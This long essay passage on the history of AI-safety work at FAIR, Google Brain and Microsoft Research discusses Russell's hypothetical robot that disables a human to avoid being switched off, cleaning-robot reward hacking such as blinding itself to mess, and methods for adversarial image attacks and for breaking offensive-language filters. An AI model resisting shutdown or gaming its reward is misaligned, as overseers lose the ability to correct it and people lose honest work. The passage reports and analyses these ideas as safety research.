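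Russell illustrated it with a simple decision problem. A robot's only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person may switch it off before it finishes, with some small probability *p*, and the robot can press a button that disables the person first. If fetching the coffee earns a reward of 1, the robot's expected reward is 1 − *p* if it leaves the button alone and 1 if it presses it, so it does best by pressing, however small *p* is. Zador objected that in reality attacking people would be dangerous for the robot, because they would retaliate. If that danger reduces the expected reward from pressing by *c*, the robot presses only if *c* is less than *p*. This makes the violent solution much less likely, but the robot still has a reason to look for a less risky way to stay on. Zador suggested one, an impenetrable forcefield around the off switch. Russell replied that researchers are also trying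 to avoid robots that nobody can switch off.

### LeCun's answer to Russell

LeCun replied that he understood the argument but thought it relevant only in "a fantasy world". In such a world, people would be clever enough to build a superintelligent machine and foolish enough to give it a bad objective with no safeguards. He made five points:

1. Once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no further reason to protect itself.
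2. Nobody sensible would give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguard terms.
3. Designers would include a way to add new terms later, as societies do when they pass laws.
4. Even a superintelligent machine would be open to physical attack. A virus has almost no intelligence and can still kill a person.
5. A second machine designed only to stop the first would win, given similar computing power, because specialised machines beat general ones.

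The first point helps only with tasks that end, and many valuable jobs, such as running a power grid, do not. The second and third are the strongest because they describe what good engineers normally do. But Russell's own example poses a problem for the third. New terms in the objective could stop the robot from getting its coffee, just as the off switch could, so it would have the same reason to prevent the change. Orseau and Armstrong had addressed a version of this problem three years earlier in their work on interruptible agents. The fifth point requires people to build a defender they can trust. Bengio thought Russell was worried that the defenders might be armed and also badly aligned. LeCun thought of them as police with authority only over AI systems.

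LeCun also used his own company as an example. Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, he wrote, and had dropped time spent in the app as a criterion about two years before. Russell thought this proved the opposite, because Facebook had given the wrong objective to a system that reached billions of people, which LeCun had said only very stupid people would do. The objective was wrong, as Russell said, but LeCun was right that the company could change it.

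This is less reassuring the more harm a wrong objective does before someone corrects it. LeCun expected mistakes and mentioned early jetliners that lost their wings and early cars without seat belts. Engineers made both safer partly by studying accidents. This approach works well as long as people can still learn from every accident, which those who fear AGI doubt. Bengio made the related point that as systems become more powerful, their mistakes do more harm and leave less time to react.

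The two sides agreed on more than their tone suggests. LeCun accepted that nobody can predict all the effects of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to update a machine's objective. He wrote that autonomous systems would need a trainable part in their objective so that people could teach them to behave. This resembles the learning from human preferences that OpenAI and DeepMind had tried in 2017. LeCun accepted the research problem, but not that humanity's survival might depend on it. Bengio suggested that the two sides differed partly in their tolerance for risk, since LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem and Russell was not.

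LeCun's case against early safety research depends most on his fourth premise, which concerns timing. He wrote that until someone had at least the beginnings of a design for an autonomous, intelligent machine, "we are arguing about the sex of angels". The systems of 2019 were trained in advance and then carried out a task, and they could not depart from what they had learned. Agents that devised new strategies existed only in games and simple simulations, and they learned far too inefficiently for the real world.

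Russell replied that people don't need to know how a future system will work to see the problem. Nearly all AI research at the time assumed a fixed, known objective. If researchers kept that assumption while making systems more capable, the problem would get worse whatever the design. He proposed machines that are uncertain about what people want and therefore avoid changing things whose value is unclear. Some research could thus start without a finished design, although LeCun could still doubt that the results would apply to real machines.

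Legg had seen much the same chicken-and-egg problem in 2011. He later supported a safety team, once DeepMind's agents could learn games, while LeCun looked at similar agents and still saw nothing to make safe. They disagreed about how soon AGI would come and about how bad a failure would be. Someone who thinks a failure could kill everyone has reason to fund research that may prove useless, while someone who expects failures like those of the early jetliners can reasonably wait for a design.

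LeCun thought a catastrophe very unlikely and safety research on AGI mostly premature. His tone hardened somewhat over time. In 2014 he treated the risk as a problem to take "very seriously", but in 2019 he held that existential threats "have to be explicitly designed as such". The earlier statements matter more for FAIR because, according to his Dartmouth biography, LeCun directed the laboratory only until 2017 and then became the company's chief AI scientist.

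### Zuckerberg's view

Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, was at least as dismissive. During a live broadcast in July 2017, a viewer asked him about Musk's warning that AI was the greatest risk facing civilisation. Zuckerberg said he was optimistic and didn't understand people who "drum up these doomsday scenarios", which he thought "pretty irresponsible". He added that people should be careful about what technology they build and how others will use it (Lui, 2017, *Mark Zuckerberg Says Elon Musk Is Drumming Up 'Doomsday Scenarios'*). Musk replied on Twitter that Zuckerberg's understanding was "limited". Zuckerberg then mentioned a Facebook paper that had won an award at a computer vision conference, which Fortune (2017) took as a hint that he knew more than Musk thought.

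Zuckerberg had a business reason to say this, since Musk was calling for regulation of a technology that Facebook used widely. But the remarks were consistent with his earlier behaviour. When he tried to buy DeepMind, he reportedly refused the oversight its founders demanded. So neither Zuckerberg, who controlled Facebook's money, nor LeCun, who ran its AI laboratory, showed any sign of believing that AI posed a serious risk.

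### The 2015 open letter and the Asilomar principles

LeCun nevertheless signed an open letter that many people associate with fear of AGI, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). He appears on its list of prominent signatories as head of Facebook's AI laboratory. The copy printed in AI Magazine lists the earliest signers in order, and he is eleventh, three places after the last of DeepMind's three founders.

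The letter's signers recommended more research to make AI systems robust and beneficial, called this work important and timely, and wrote that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The letter doesn't mention extinction, superintelligence or machines escaping control, so a person who sees safety as ordinary engineering could agree with all of it. LeCun's signature is therefore some evidence that he wanted research on making AI reliable to start soon, but not that he expected a catastrophe without it. Horvitz at Microsoft and Peter Norvig at Google also signed, so signing the letter doesn't explain why their laboratories and DeepMind later did different things.

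The 23 principles that came out of the institute's conference at Asilomar, California, in January 2017 are more explicit. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), people should plan for the risks of AI systems, "especially catastrophic or existential risks", in proportion to their expected impact. It is unclear whether LeCun signed the principles, but he did attend the conference. The programme in *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) lists him as giving a talk on the morning devoted to human-level AI and then joining a panel with Hassabis. He probably agreed with most of the principles, since the institute reported in *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) that at least 90% of participants supported each one.

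Even a signature would be weaker evidence of LeCun's views than it seems. Someone who thought the expected impact was tiny could endorse effort in proportion to it and still believe that very little effort was needed. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington who did sign, agreed with the principle against assuming upper limits on future AI. But it bothered him because it seemed to imply that superhuman AI was coming very soon, an idea he called a distraction from job losses and terrorism. LeCun could have signed with similar reservations, so his own writing is much better evidence of what he believed.

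### What FAIR's researchers worked on

FAIR was interested in general AI. In *CommAI*, Baroni, Joulin and colleagues (2017) set out to define and measure progress towards a "useful" general AI. They wanted a machine that could communicate in ordinary language and keep learning new tasks, with less and less explicit reward as it improved. One of the seven researchers had already moved to DeepMind when the paper came out, which suggests that the two laboratories were doing similar work.

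Their test platform lets a learner exchange only single bits with its environment. In the simplest tasks, the environment describes a pattern, such as AB repeated, and gives a string, such as ABAB, and the learner must say whether the string fits. It receives a reward for a correct answer and a correction in simple English for a wrong one. Harder tasks combine patterns with "and", "or" and "not", or ask the learner to produce a string. A learner that understood the instructions, rather than memorising the answers, should learn each new task faster than the last.

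CommAI touches on a question that also interested the safety teams, which is how a person can tell a machine what to do without writing a score for every task. But Baroni and colleagues treated this entirely as a matter of ability. Their tests can catch a learner that misunderstands an instruction, but not one that understands it and gets its reward in some way nobody wanted. DeepMind's gridworlds examined that second failure later the same year. GCRI included CommAI in its survey of AGI projects.

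FAIR's clearest safety research dealt with offensive language. Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, wanted a filter that would hold up against people trying to get past it. Microsoft's chatbot Tay had shown why this mattered, since its developers had to shut it down after hostile users attacked it. The method repeats three steps:

1. Researchers build a classifier that marks messages as safe or offensive. The first version learned from comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages.
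2. Paid workers try to break it by writing messages that they consider offensive but the classifier marks as safe. A message counts as offensive if it would not be acceptable in a friendly conversation with someone the writer had just met online.
3. The researchers retrain the classifier on the successful attacks, and the workers attack the new version.

Dinan and colleagues ran three rounds and collected 1,000 attacks in each. For comparison, they asked workers for another 3,000 offensive messages with no classifier to beat, and trained a second series of classifiers on those. They scored the results with F1, which combines the share of flagged messages that are offensive, *P*, with the share of offensive messages that the classifier catches, *R*. F1 is 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), and the best score is 100.

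| Classifier | F1 on the attacks | F1 on ordinary offensive messages | F1 on Wikipedia comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 0.0 | 68.1 | 83.3 |
| Retrained on ordinary offensive messages | 41.8 | 88.0 | 82.1 |
| Retrained on attacks | 67.6 | 83.7 | 78.0 |

The first version scored zero by design, since a message entered the collection only if it fooled that version. Comparing 41.8 with 67.6 is fairer, because those two classifiers trained on the same number of new messages. Training on attacks helped a great deal against attacks of the same kind, but it lowered scores by about four points on each of the other two tests. The attacks were also subtler than ordinary offensive messages. In a sample from the first round, none of the attacks contained profanity, compared with 13% of the ordinary messages, and about twice as many used negation.

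Dinan and colleagues kept collecting human judgements so that the model would stay reliable, as was done in the backflip experiment. Unlike the backflip researchers, they aimed to protect people from abuse in existing chatbots and forums, which makes this responsible-AI work.

### FAIR and the four tests

FAIR passes the first test only loosely, because the named people who worked on a form of safety as part of their jobs were studying offensive language. The second test is open even for this work, since a study with repeated rounds suggests some persistence, but one paper is not evidence of a lasting remit. On the third test, Baroni and colleagues had an agenda for advanced AI that did not include safety, and the dialogue researchers studied safety in present systems. Management backing for research on AGI's dangers would have been surprising, given what LeCun and Zuckerberg said about them.

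FAIR therefore probably had no AGI safety team in this period, though the public record can't quite rule one out. One or two researchers may have worked on the subject under a name such as robustness or reinforcement learning, but a larger group would have been hard to miss. The Asilomar programme also suggests that FAIR had no such team, though the organisers may have invited mainly people they knew. OpenAI and DeepMind both had safety researchers among the speakers, including Amodei, Christiano, Krakovna and Leike, while the only speaker listed from Facebook was LeCun.

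Finding such a team at FAIR would be strong evidence against the founder-belief account, since both the founder and the laboratory head dismissed the danger. Its absence is weaker evidence for the account. Researchers who feared AGI could apply to DeepMind or OpenAI instead, so LeCun may never have had to turn down a proposal for a team. In that case, his beliefs may have mattered mostly by deterring people from applying to FAIR.

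## The view that researchers start safety work: Google Brain

Perhaps nobody at FAIR proposed a safety team, so LeCun may never have had to turn one down. At Google Brain, researchers did start safety work on their own initiative. In June 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) set out five research problems that became one of the field's founding technical agendas. Seven weeks later Jeff Dean, who led Brain, publicly dismissed the fear of an AI apocalypse. This suggests that safety work did not begin only where leaders feared AGI.

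*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had six authors, three of whom worked at Google Brain (Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané). John Schulman was at OpenAI, Jacob Steinhardt at Stanford and Paul Christiano at Berkeley. In *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), OpenAI credited Brain's researchers with leading the project. However, some of the support came from people who did fear AGI. Christiano did a small part of his work as a contractor at OpenAI and had a grant from the Future of Life Institute, whose grant programme was funded mostly by Musk.

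### Five ways a cleaning robot can go wrong

The paper is about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. Its running example is an imaginary robot that cleans an office.

| Problem | What goes wrong | Cleaning-robot example |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | The objective covers one task and ignores everything else | It knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way |
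| Reward hacking | The robot scores well without doing the job | It disables its vision so that it sees no mess, or covers the mess up |
| Scalable oversight | People can't check every decision | It must learn to bin candy wrappers and keep stray phones, while rarely asking whose they are |
| Safe exploration | Trying things out can do serious damage | It should experiment with mopping, but not by putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet |
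| Distributional shift | Conditions in use differ from those in training | It learned to clean offices, and its habits are dangerous on a factory floor |

In the first two cases, the designers have written down the wrong objective. In the third, they know what they want but can't practically check for it often. The last two can happen even when the objective is right, because the robot is still learning or has learned from the wrong examples.

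The side-effects problem shows why simple fixes tend to fail. A designer can subtract points for breaking the vase, but an office contains too many breakable things to list. A more general fix is to penalise change. If *s*₀ is the state of the room at the start and *s* is its state now, the robot loses points in proportion to the distance *d*(*s*, *s*₀). But this robot would resist every change, including those people make, so it might put back a chair somebody had just moved. Amodei and colleagues suggest comparing the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. The robot then loses no points for the moved chair. This has problems too, since a robot that suddenly does nothing while carrying a heavy box may cause an accident. The result also depends on how the designer measures distance, because a spinning fan could count as a constant feature of the room or as something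 that changes all the time.

A standard statistical remedy for distributional shift is to give more weight to the training examples that resemble the new conditions. An example *x* gets the weight *p*\*(*x*)/*p*₀(*x*), its probability in use divided by its probability in training. Suppose 90% of the training pictures show offices and 10% show factories, but the robot will spend half its time in each. Each office picture then gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and each factory picture 0.5/0.1, or 5. If only 0.1% of the training pictures showed factories, each would get a weight of 500, and the robot's behaviour in factories would depend on a handful of pictures. The method also assumes that the right response to a given picture is the same in training and in use. Nobody can test this without labelled examples from the new setting, so the system may fail without anyone noticing.

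Machine-learning researchers had already studied most of these problems, but in separate literatures. Amodei and colleagues put them together, related them to recent systems and proposed experiments that researchers could run immediately.

### Safety as accident prevention

The paper mostly sets superintelligence aside. Its introduction cites Bostrom's book but argues that researchers "need not invoke these extreme scenarios" to discuss accidents productively, and that invoking them can make the discussion speculative and imprecise. Olah (2016) took the same position in Google's announcement, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, calling most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative" and describing the five problems as minor at present but important for future systems.

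This framing was partly strategic. In a recorded conversation among the founders of Anthropic, the AI company that Amodei and Olah later co-founded, one speaker, apparently Olah, called the paper "almost a kind of political project". Many people did not take safety seriously at the time, so the plan was to collect problems that most researchers would find reasonable and recruit credible authors from several institutions. The speaker remembered talking to 20 researchers at Brain to build support for publishing the paper, and now thinks it holds up better as a way of building consensus than as a list of the right problems.

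The paper seems to have won support inside and outside Google Brain. Amodei and colleagues thank Greg Corrado, one of Brain's founders, for detailed feedback, Dean for helpful discussions, and the whole Brain team for encouraging them to publish. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety with Dario Amodei and Seth Baum* (Conn, 2016), Amodei said the press had treated him and his coauthors as serious engineers. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who had argued publicly against long-term fears about AI, praised them for asking the right questions. Amodei thought much of the doubt about AI risk had come from vagueness about how anyone could work on it.

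But Amodei also seems to have believed in the framing. He told Conn that researchers should, for now, study failures they could test in real systems, and that the disasters Bostrom described were mostly the same problems in a much more powerful machine. A year later, at a laboratory where he could talk freely about AGI, his view had hardly changed. According to *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (jefftk, 2017), he still thought that safety research should be valuable as ordinary machine learning even to someone who didn't care about the long term.

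Google had also had a recent accident of its own in 2015, when its photo service labelled Black people as gorillas. Amodei attributed this partly to training pictures that showed mostly white people. He told Conn it was an example of distributional shift and one reason for his interest in safety. A Google manager could therefore support the paper without having any opinion about AGI. It is harder to say whether Google would have blocked a paper about superintelligence, since nobody at Brain is known to have submitted one. Public remarks by Google's AI leaders suggest that they would have liked such a paper much less.

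### What Brain's leaders and Larry Page believed

In a Reddit question-and-answer session on 11 August 2016, Dean wrote that he was not worried about an AI apocalypse, which he considered "a completely made-up fear", but that the lack of diversity among AI researchers did concern him. This account comes from a Recode article reposted by the blogger JL (2016). The Australian Computer Society (ACS) reported that in the same session Dean was also concerned about "AI safety and policy". The two statements are consistent if Dean, like the paper, thought of safety as the prevention of accidents. He did not hold a risk belief, since he dismissed the catastrophe, but he was willing to see people work on safety.

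John Giannandrea, Google's head of search and AI, was more dismissive. Huddleston (2017), in *Google’s AI Chief Is ‘Definitely Not Worried About the AI Apocalypse’*, reports that at a conference Giannandrea called the leap to superhuman intelligence and its ethical problems "unwarranted and borderline irresponsible". He thought current systems were less general than a four-year-old child. Andrew Ng, another of Brain's founders, had compared such worries to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, though he had moved to Baidu by then. Years later, in his newsletter The Batch, Ng still thought that warnings of extinction were based more on science fiction than on science. Geoffrey Hinton, Brain's most famous researcher, did come to fear AI, but Futurism's *Fear and Loathing* dates his public regret to 2023, after he had left Google, so it can't explain what Brain did in 2016.

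The evidence about Larry Page, Google's co-founder, is much thinner, because he has said little in public about AGI risk. The best-supported story is his argument with Musk at the 2015 birthday party, because the physicist Max Tegmark also witnessed it and described it in his book *Life 3.0* (2017). Tegmark wrote that Page argued that digital life was the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution and accused Musk of being "specieist" for favouring carbon-based life. Tegmark was not neutral, since he ran the Future of Life Institute, which Musk funded, but he published this long before Musk sued OpenAI.

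Other well-known claims rest only on Musk's account. In a 2023 television interview, Musk said he used to stay at Page's house and talk with him about AI late into the night. He said Page did not take safety seriously enough and wanted something like a "digital god" as soon as possible. Musk was starting a rival AI company at the time. His emails from 2015 and 2016 show that he already feared what Google might do with AGI, but they are not evidence of what Page said.

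Dean thought the catastrophe was imaginary, while Page, if Tegmark remembered correctly, thought that machines might well succeed people and that this could be good. Neither view gives a leader much reason to fund an AGI safety team. Dean and Giannandrea probably mattered more than Page, since nothing suggests that he ever intervened in Brain's research on safety, and from 2015 he ran Google's parent company, Alphabet, while Sundar Pichai ran Google.

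### Why Amodei and Olah left

OpenAI published its post about the paper on 21 June 2016, and Google published its own a day later. Amodei joined OpenAI in July. Olah stayed at Brain for about two more years. IQ.wiki, which is a weak source for exact dates, lists him at Google Brain from 2014 to 2018 and at OpenAI from 2018 to 2020. 80,000 Hours lists the same employers in the same order, followed by Anthropic.

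These departures can be read in two ways, both of which assume that researchers can start safety work at almost any good laboratory. The two researchers may simply have changed jobs, as AI researchers often did. Or safety work may last only where leaders want it, so people who care about it eventually move to such a place.

Some facts favour the first reading. OpenAI was interested in Amodei before the paper existed. In the Anthropic conversation, a co-founder who is evidently Dario's sister, Daniela Amodei, recalled that when Brockman, her former boss at the payments company Stripe, was starting OpenAI, she told him he would be lucky to get Dario. A job offer that grew out of this connection would not be evidence of how Brain treated safety. Researchers also moved in the other direction. Ian Goodfellow, who did much of the early work on adversarial examples, left Brain for OpenAI in 2016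 and returned the next year. Catherine Olsson, an engineer who cared about AI's long-term effects, left OpenAI to join his team at Brain.

Brain's researchers wrote the agenda, but laboratories with safety teams did much of the follow-up work, which supports the second reading. Amodei told Conn in August 2016 that he would write papers testing the five problems in real systems, and that he expected to keep collaborating with Google. OpenAI worked with DeepMind on the best-known result, the backflip experiment, which addressed scalable oversight. The 2016 paper had also proposed a set of toy environments in which careless agents would come to harm, and DeepMind built very similar ones, its gridworlds, the next year. One of the builders was Krakovna, who had called the agenda a "milestone" in *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain* (Krakovna, 2016), a few months before DeepMind hired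 her.

Amodei said he moved because OpenAI had talented researchers and a good environment for thinking about safety, which fits both readings. Better evidence is not public. A record of Google refusing a request for permanent safety posts would strongly support the second reading, while an offer of such a post that Amodei or Olah turned down would support the first. It would also help to know whether Brain researchers interested in safety left sooner than their colleagues in the same years, since OpenAI was hiring from Google in any case.

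It is unclear whether safety was part of Amodei's job at Brain. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Dario Amodei* describes his work there as extending the capabilities of neural networks, while Microsoft's *Fireside Chat with Dario Amodei* lists language processing and safety. Amodei remembered writing the paper to procrastinate on another project, which he had since forgotten. This suggests that Brain gave him the freedom to write about safety but had not hired him to do so. In 2017 he told jefftk that companies tend to underinvest in safety research because it pays off more in the long run than the short run, and that the topics people explore depend heavily on their individual interests. If he was right, a laboratory that relies on personal interest can lose its safety work when one or two people leave.

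### The work that continued at Brain

Brain did not lose all of it. Research on adversarial examples had started before the 2016 paper and went on after Amodei left. The basic experiment is in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), by Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy, all then at Google. They wanted to know why a tiny change to a picture could completely change a neural network's answer. Their method works out, for each pixel, whether making it slightly brighter or darker would increase the network's error, and then moves every pixel by the same small amount ε in the harmful direction:

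*x*′ = *x* + ε · sign(∇ₓ*J*),

where *x* is the picture, *J* is the network's error and ∇ₓ*J* records how the error responds to each pixel.

Each change is tiny, but they all shift the model's output in the same direction. Suppose a simple model multiplies 150,000 pixel values by weights that average 0.01 in size, then adds up the results. Changing every pixel by 0.007 can shift the total by 150,000 × 0.01 × 0.007, or 10.5, which is easily enough to change the answer. In the best-known example, a network classified a photograph as a panda with 57.7% confidence. After a change too small for a person to see, it classified the photograph as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence.

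Goodfellow and colleagues then tested a defence on handwritten digits, using larger changes that still left the digits readable. An ordinary network got 89.4% of the altered digits wrong. When they included altered digits in its training, the error rate fell to 17.9%, but the network's average confidence in its remaining wrong answers was 81.4%. Other researchers later found stronger attacks that defeated many defences of this kind.

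This work is loosely connected with AGI. In *PhD or programming?* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Olsson argued that powerful future systems will probably use machine learning, and that adversarial examples show that present systems don't learn the concepts people want them to learn. She also thought it very unlikely that anyone would attack a real system by changing every pixel a little, and called this a useful toy problem. She said that Brain did basic research across everything machine learning might be good for, without the focus on general intelligence that DeepMind and OpenAI had.

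Research on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, also continued at Brain after Olah, its best-known researcher there, left. Olah had helped to create DeepDream at Brain, as 80,000 Hours notes. DeepDream repeatedly alters a picture to strengthen whatever a chosen part of the network responds to. For example, a network trained on many animals may fill a photograph of clouds with dogs. Been Kim and others at Brain continued to develop ways to test whether a network uses a concept that people understand, such as stripes when it recognises a zebra.

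Google's work on fairness and ethics came closest to a permanent team. Margaret Mitchell started an Ethical AI group at Google in 2017, and Timnit Gebru joined as co-leader the next year. The group was part of the research organisation that Dean headed from 2018. In late 2020 Google told Gebru to withdraw a paper on the harms of large language models or remove its employees' names from it. Gebru set conditions and said she would plan to leave if Google did not meet them. Google treated this as an immediate resignation, but Gebru said Google had fired her. Dean told staff the paper had not met Google's standard for publication. In February 2021 Google dismissed Mitchell, who had been collecting evidence about how it treated Gebru, and said she had moved confidential files out of the company.

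This was responsible-AI work, so it is only indirect evidence about AGI safety. But it shows that named staff and a continuing remit did not protect a team at Google once its findings became inconvenient. It is also a reason to doubt that a leader's statements reliably predict how a team will be treated. In 2016 Dean had named diversity in AI research as a particular concern, and Gebru was one of the field's leading advocates for it. The paper on accidents had never put management in this position, because it criticised no important product and received flattering press coverage.

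Brain did serious safety research but had no AGI safety team, because no single group there met all four criteria. Goodfellow's group had named people whose job was to study robustness, and its remit outlasted any single project, but its published work was mostly about existing image classifiers. The 2016 paper set out an agenda directed towards advanced AI, but no group had the job of carrying it out. Management offered encouragement, publicity and posts for related research, but Brain is not known to have set aside any posts for AGI safety.

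This counts against the strong version of the founder-belief account, that nobody does safety work unless the founders are afraid. It counts much less against the weaker claim that founders' fears lead companies to form teams for that research.

### Whether DeepMind made a team at Brain unnecessary

Google may not have needed a second AGI safety team, because it already owned DeepMind and so was in effect paying for one in London. A sensible manager in California might have left the subject to DeepMind. If so, Brain's lack of such a team is weak evidence of what Dean or Giannandrea believed.

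Google did not usually divide work so neatly between the two laboratories. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google Brain AMA*, both worked on detecting an eye disease and held regular meetings about health care, and a Brain intern had helped to shape part of AlphaGo. Both also did basic research on neural networks. Since Google accepted this much overlap elsewhere, it would have needed a special reason to avoid it in safety. When the Brain paper came out, DeepMind had published one safety paper, less than three weeks earlier, and it made its known safety hires later that year. Brain's managers could therefore hardly have relied on a large programme at DeepMind, though they may have known about plans that were not public.

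If Google had deliberately assigned safety to DeepMind, it would also have been natural to offer Amodei a place there, but he went to OpenAI, a competitor. He may just have wanted to stay in California, since OpenAI was in San Francisco and DeepMind was in London. A document in which Google's managers discussed who should cover safety would settle the matter, but none has become public.

The division-of-labour argument is more convincing for the years after 2016. By 2018 DeepMind had a full agenda and was looking for more staff, and a Brain researcher who wanted to work on AGI safety could probably have joined that team without leaving Alphabet. This makes Brain a less independent comparison case than FAIR, which had no such sister laboratory. Google also paid for an AGI safety team for years while its own head of AI called worries about AGI borderline irresponsible. Google's leaders could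 fund the team without sharing DeepMind's fears, as long as they wanted DeepMind and were willing to let Legg and his colleagues decide what to study.

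## The view that shared studies and company committees should handle risk: Microsoft Research

Microsoft Research is hard to class as either a worried or an unworried laboratory. In 2008, two years before DeepMind began, Eric Horvitz, one of its senior researchers, organised a study that considered whether people could lose control of intelligent machines. He did not expect this to happen, but he thought computer scientists should examine the question together. Over the next eight years he helped set up a century-long study at Stanford, an association of AI companies and an ethics committee at Microsoft, none of which was an AGI safety team.

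### The 2008–2009 panel on long-term AI futures

Horvitz was then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). He and Bart Selman of Cornell University chaired a panel of 25 researchers, including Andrew Ng, later a founder of Google Brain. According to AAAI, the panel's task included responding to concerns that people might lose control of intelligent machines. The panel was also asked to consider the "intelligence explosion", the statistician I. J. Good's idea of machines designing machines more intelligent than themselves.

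The members worked in three subgroups, by email and phone, for several months. In February 2009, 19 of them met for two days at Asilomar, California. That August the chairs published an interim report, Horvitz and Selman (2009), *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, which includes these recommendations:

| Subgroup | What its members discussed | Research they thought worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
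| Pace, concerns and control | Intelligence explosion, loss of control | Ways to understand and verify the range of things a complex system might do; a better definition of "intelligence explosion" |
| Shorter-term challenges | Privacy, criminal uses of AI, working with machines | AI that protects privacy and explains its reasoning; defences against intelligent malware |
| Ethical and legal issues | Liability, weapons, machines that seem to have feelings | Joint work with ethicists, psychologists and legal scholars |

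Horvitz and Selman reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and any large-scale loss of control. The first subgroup wanted scientists to tell the public that such outcomes were unlikely and to turn attention to shorter-term problems. Horvitz was blunter with the press. Slashdot's *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009) quotes him saying that technologists were "replacing religion" with ideas that resembled the Rapture.

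The panel was not unanimous. David McAllester, who chaired the subgroup on control, was certain that computers would eventually out-think people and thought they might do so within a couple of decades, according to Computational Complexity's *The Singularity* (2009), which drew on a conversation with him. The panel's recommendation to verify what complex systems might do also resembles later work by safety teams. Orseau and Armstrong's 2016 proof about interruptible agents, for example, establishes in advance how a certain kind of agent will behave. But the panel had no staff or money to offer for this research, and its members went back to their own jobs.

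Horvitz and Selman chose Asilomar partly because biologists had met there in 1975 to agree on precautions for genetic engineering. They thought the biologists had faced a more urgent problem, since progress in AI was gradual and many researchers found it disappointingly slow. This is reassuring only while progress stays slow. The reprint of *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2012) still described the final report as not yet issued. In a comment published with the reprint, the machine-learning researcher Itamar Arel wrote that a breakthrough might not be far off and that dismissing such scenarios could prove a historic mistake.

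### The One Hundred Year Study and the Partnership on AI

Horvitz concluded from the panel that one meeting could not deal with so many questions. In early 2014 he proposed a permanent study to Stanford University, which launched it that December. The study is meant to last at least a century, and a new panel of experts reports about every five years. *One-Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) lists 18 suggested topics for it, including loss of control. Horvitz asked what research would help people understand and prevent the rise of a dangerous superintelligence. He also thought that fears about AI needed an answer "even if they are unwarranted", partly because they might hold up valuable research.

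The first panel, which reported in September 2016, barely discussed this topic. Its 17 members studied how AI might change life in North American cities by 2030, in areas such as transport, health care and policing. They focused on specialised systems because they thought general intelligence was much further off. Grosz and Stone (2018) wrote in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence* that a general-purpose AI capability "remains science fiction". Both had served on the 2009 panel, and Stone had chaired the 2016 one. A study that reports every five years is slow to correct such a judgement. In November 2026, Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) carried a notice of the third report, which found that AI had advanced faster than both expectations and governance.

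The Partnership on AI brought companies together instead of individual experts. Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft announced it on 28 September 2016, so the parent companies of all three comparison laboratories were founding members. Horvitz and Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind were its first co-chairs. LeCun represented Facebook and Greg Corrado Google (Conn, 2016, *The Biggest Companies in AI Partner to Keep AI Safe*).

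The founders planned a board of ten, half from outside the companies, to recommend good practice on matters such as fairness, privacy and reliability. Parloff (2016), in *AI Partnership Launched by Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, and Microsoft*, thought the companies also wanted to calm public fears about AI. The companies were paying for the organisation, but Horvitz told Xconomy that it would be "fiercely independent" (*Tech Giants’ Partnership To Explore Ethics, Societal Impacts of AI*).

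The Partnership set up a working group on "safety-critical AI", with Ashish Kapoor of Microsoft as one of its two chairs. Partnership on AI's *“Safety-Critical AI” Working Group launches in San Francisco* describes a plan to consider both how present systems can behave well in uncertain or hostile conditions and what future systems would need to be safe. But DeepMind was also a founding member, and it had its own safety team by the end of 2016, so membership can't explain why some laboratories had teams and others did not.

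### Horvitz and Gates in January 2015

In January 2015 Horvitz and Bill Gates gave nearly opposite answers to the question the 2009 panel had considered. In a video about a research prize he had just won, Horvitz mentioned the concern that people might lose control of some kinds of AI and said, "I fundamentally don't think that's going to happen." He expected developers to be careful about how they used AI, and the risk he acknowledged was to privacy, according to the BBC's *Out of control AI will not kill us, believes Microsoft Research chief*. In an essay he had co-written, quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft research chief hits back at AI doom & gloom*, he described doomsday scenarios as closer to science fiction than to fact.

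During a Reddit question-and-answer session on 28 January, a user asked Gates how much of an existential threat superintelligence would be. Gates replied that he was concerned and did not understand why some people were not. He expected that machines would first do many jobs without being superintelligent, and that a few decades later they would be intelligent enough to be a concern. Engadget's *Bill Gates doesn't get why we're not worried about super intelligent AI* (2015) notes that he had told another interviewer the week before that he was not trying to "stop things or slow things down".

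Microsoft thus had a worried founder and no AGI safety team. This is a weak counterexample to the founder-belief account, because Gates no longer ran the company and had not called for work to begin. He still sat on Microsoft's board and advised its chief executive, so he could probably have asked for a small team, but there is no public sign that he did.

The account can still hold if it is limited to founders who control the budget and think the work is urgent. This version is more plausible than the original but harder to test. It excludes Gates and would exclude most other founders of old companies, which leaves mainly young laboratories like DeepMind and OpenAI as cases.

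Horvitz is a better test of whether a laboratory head's beliefs matter. He directed Microsoft Research's main laboratory, in Redmond, and told the BBC that more than a quarter of its attention and resources went to AI, so he could presumably have found posts for a few safety researchers. He thought scientists should examine the long-term risks early, but he did not expect a catastrophe, so he counts only partly as someone who believed in the risk.

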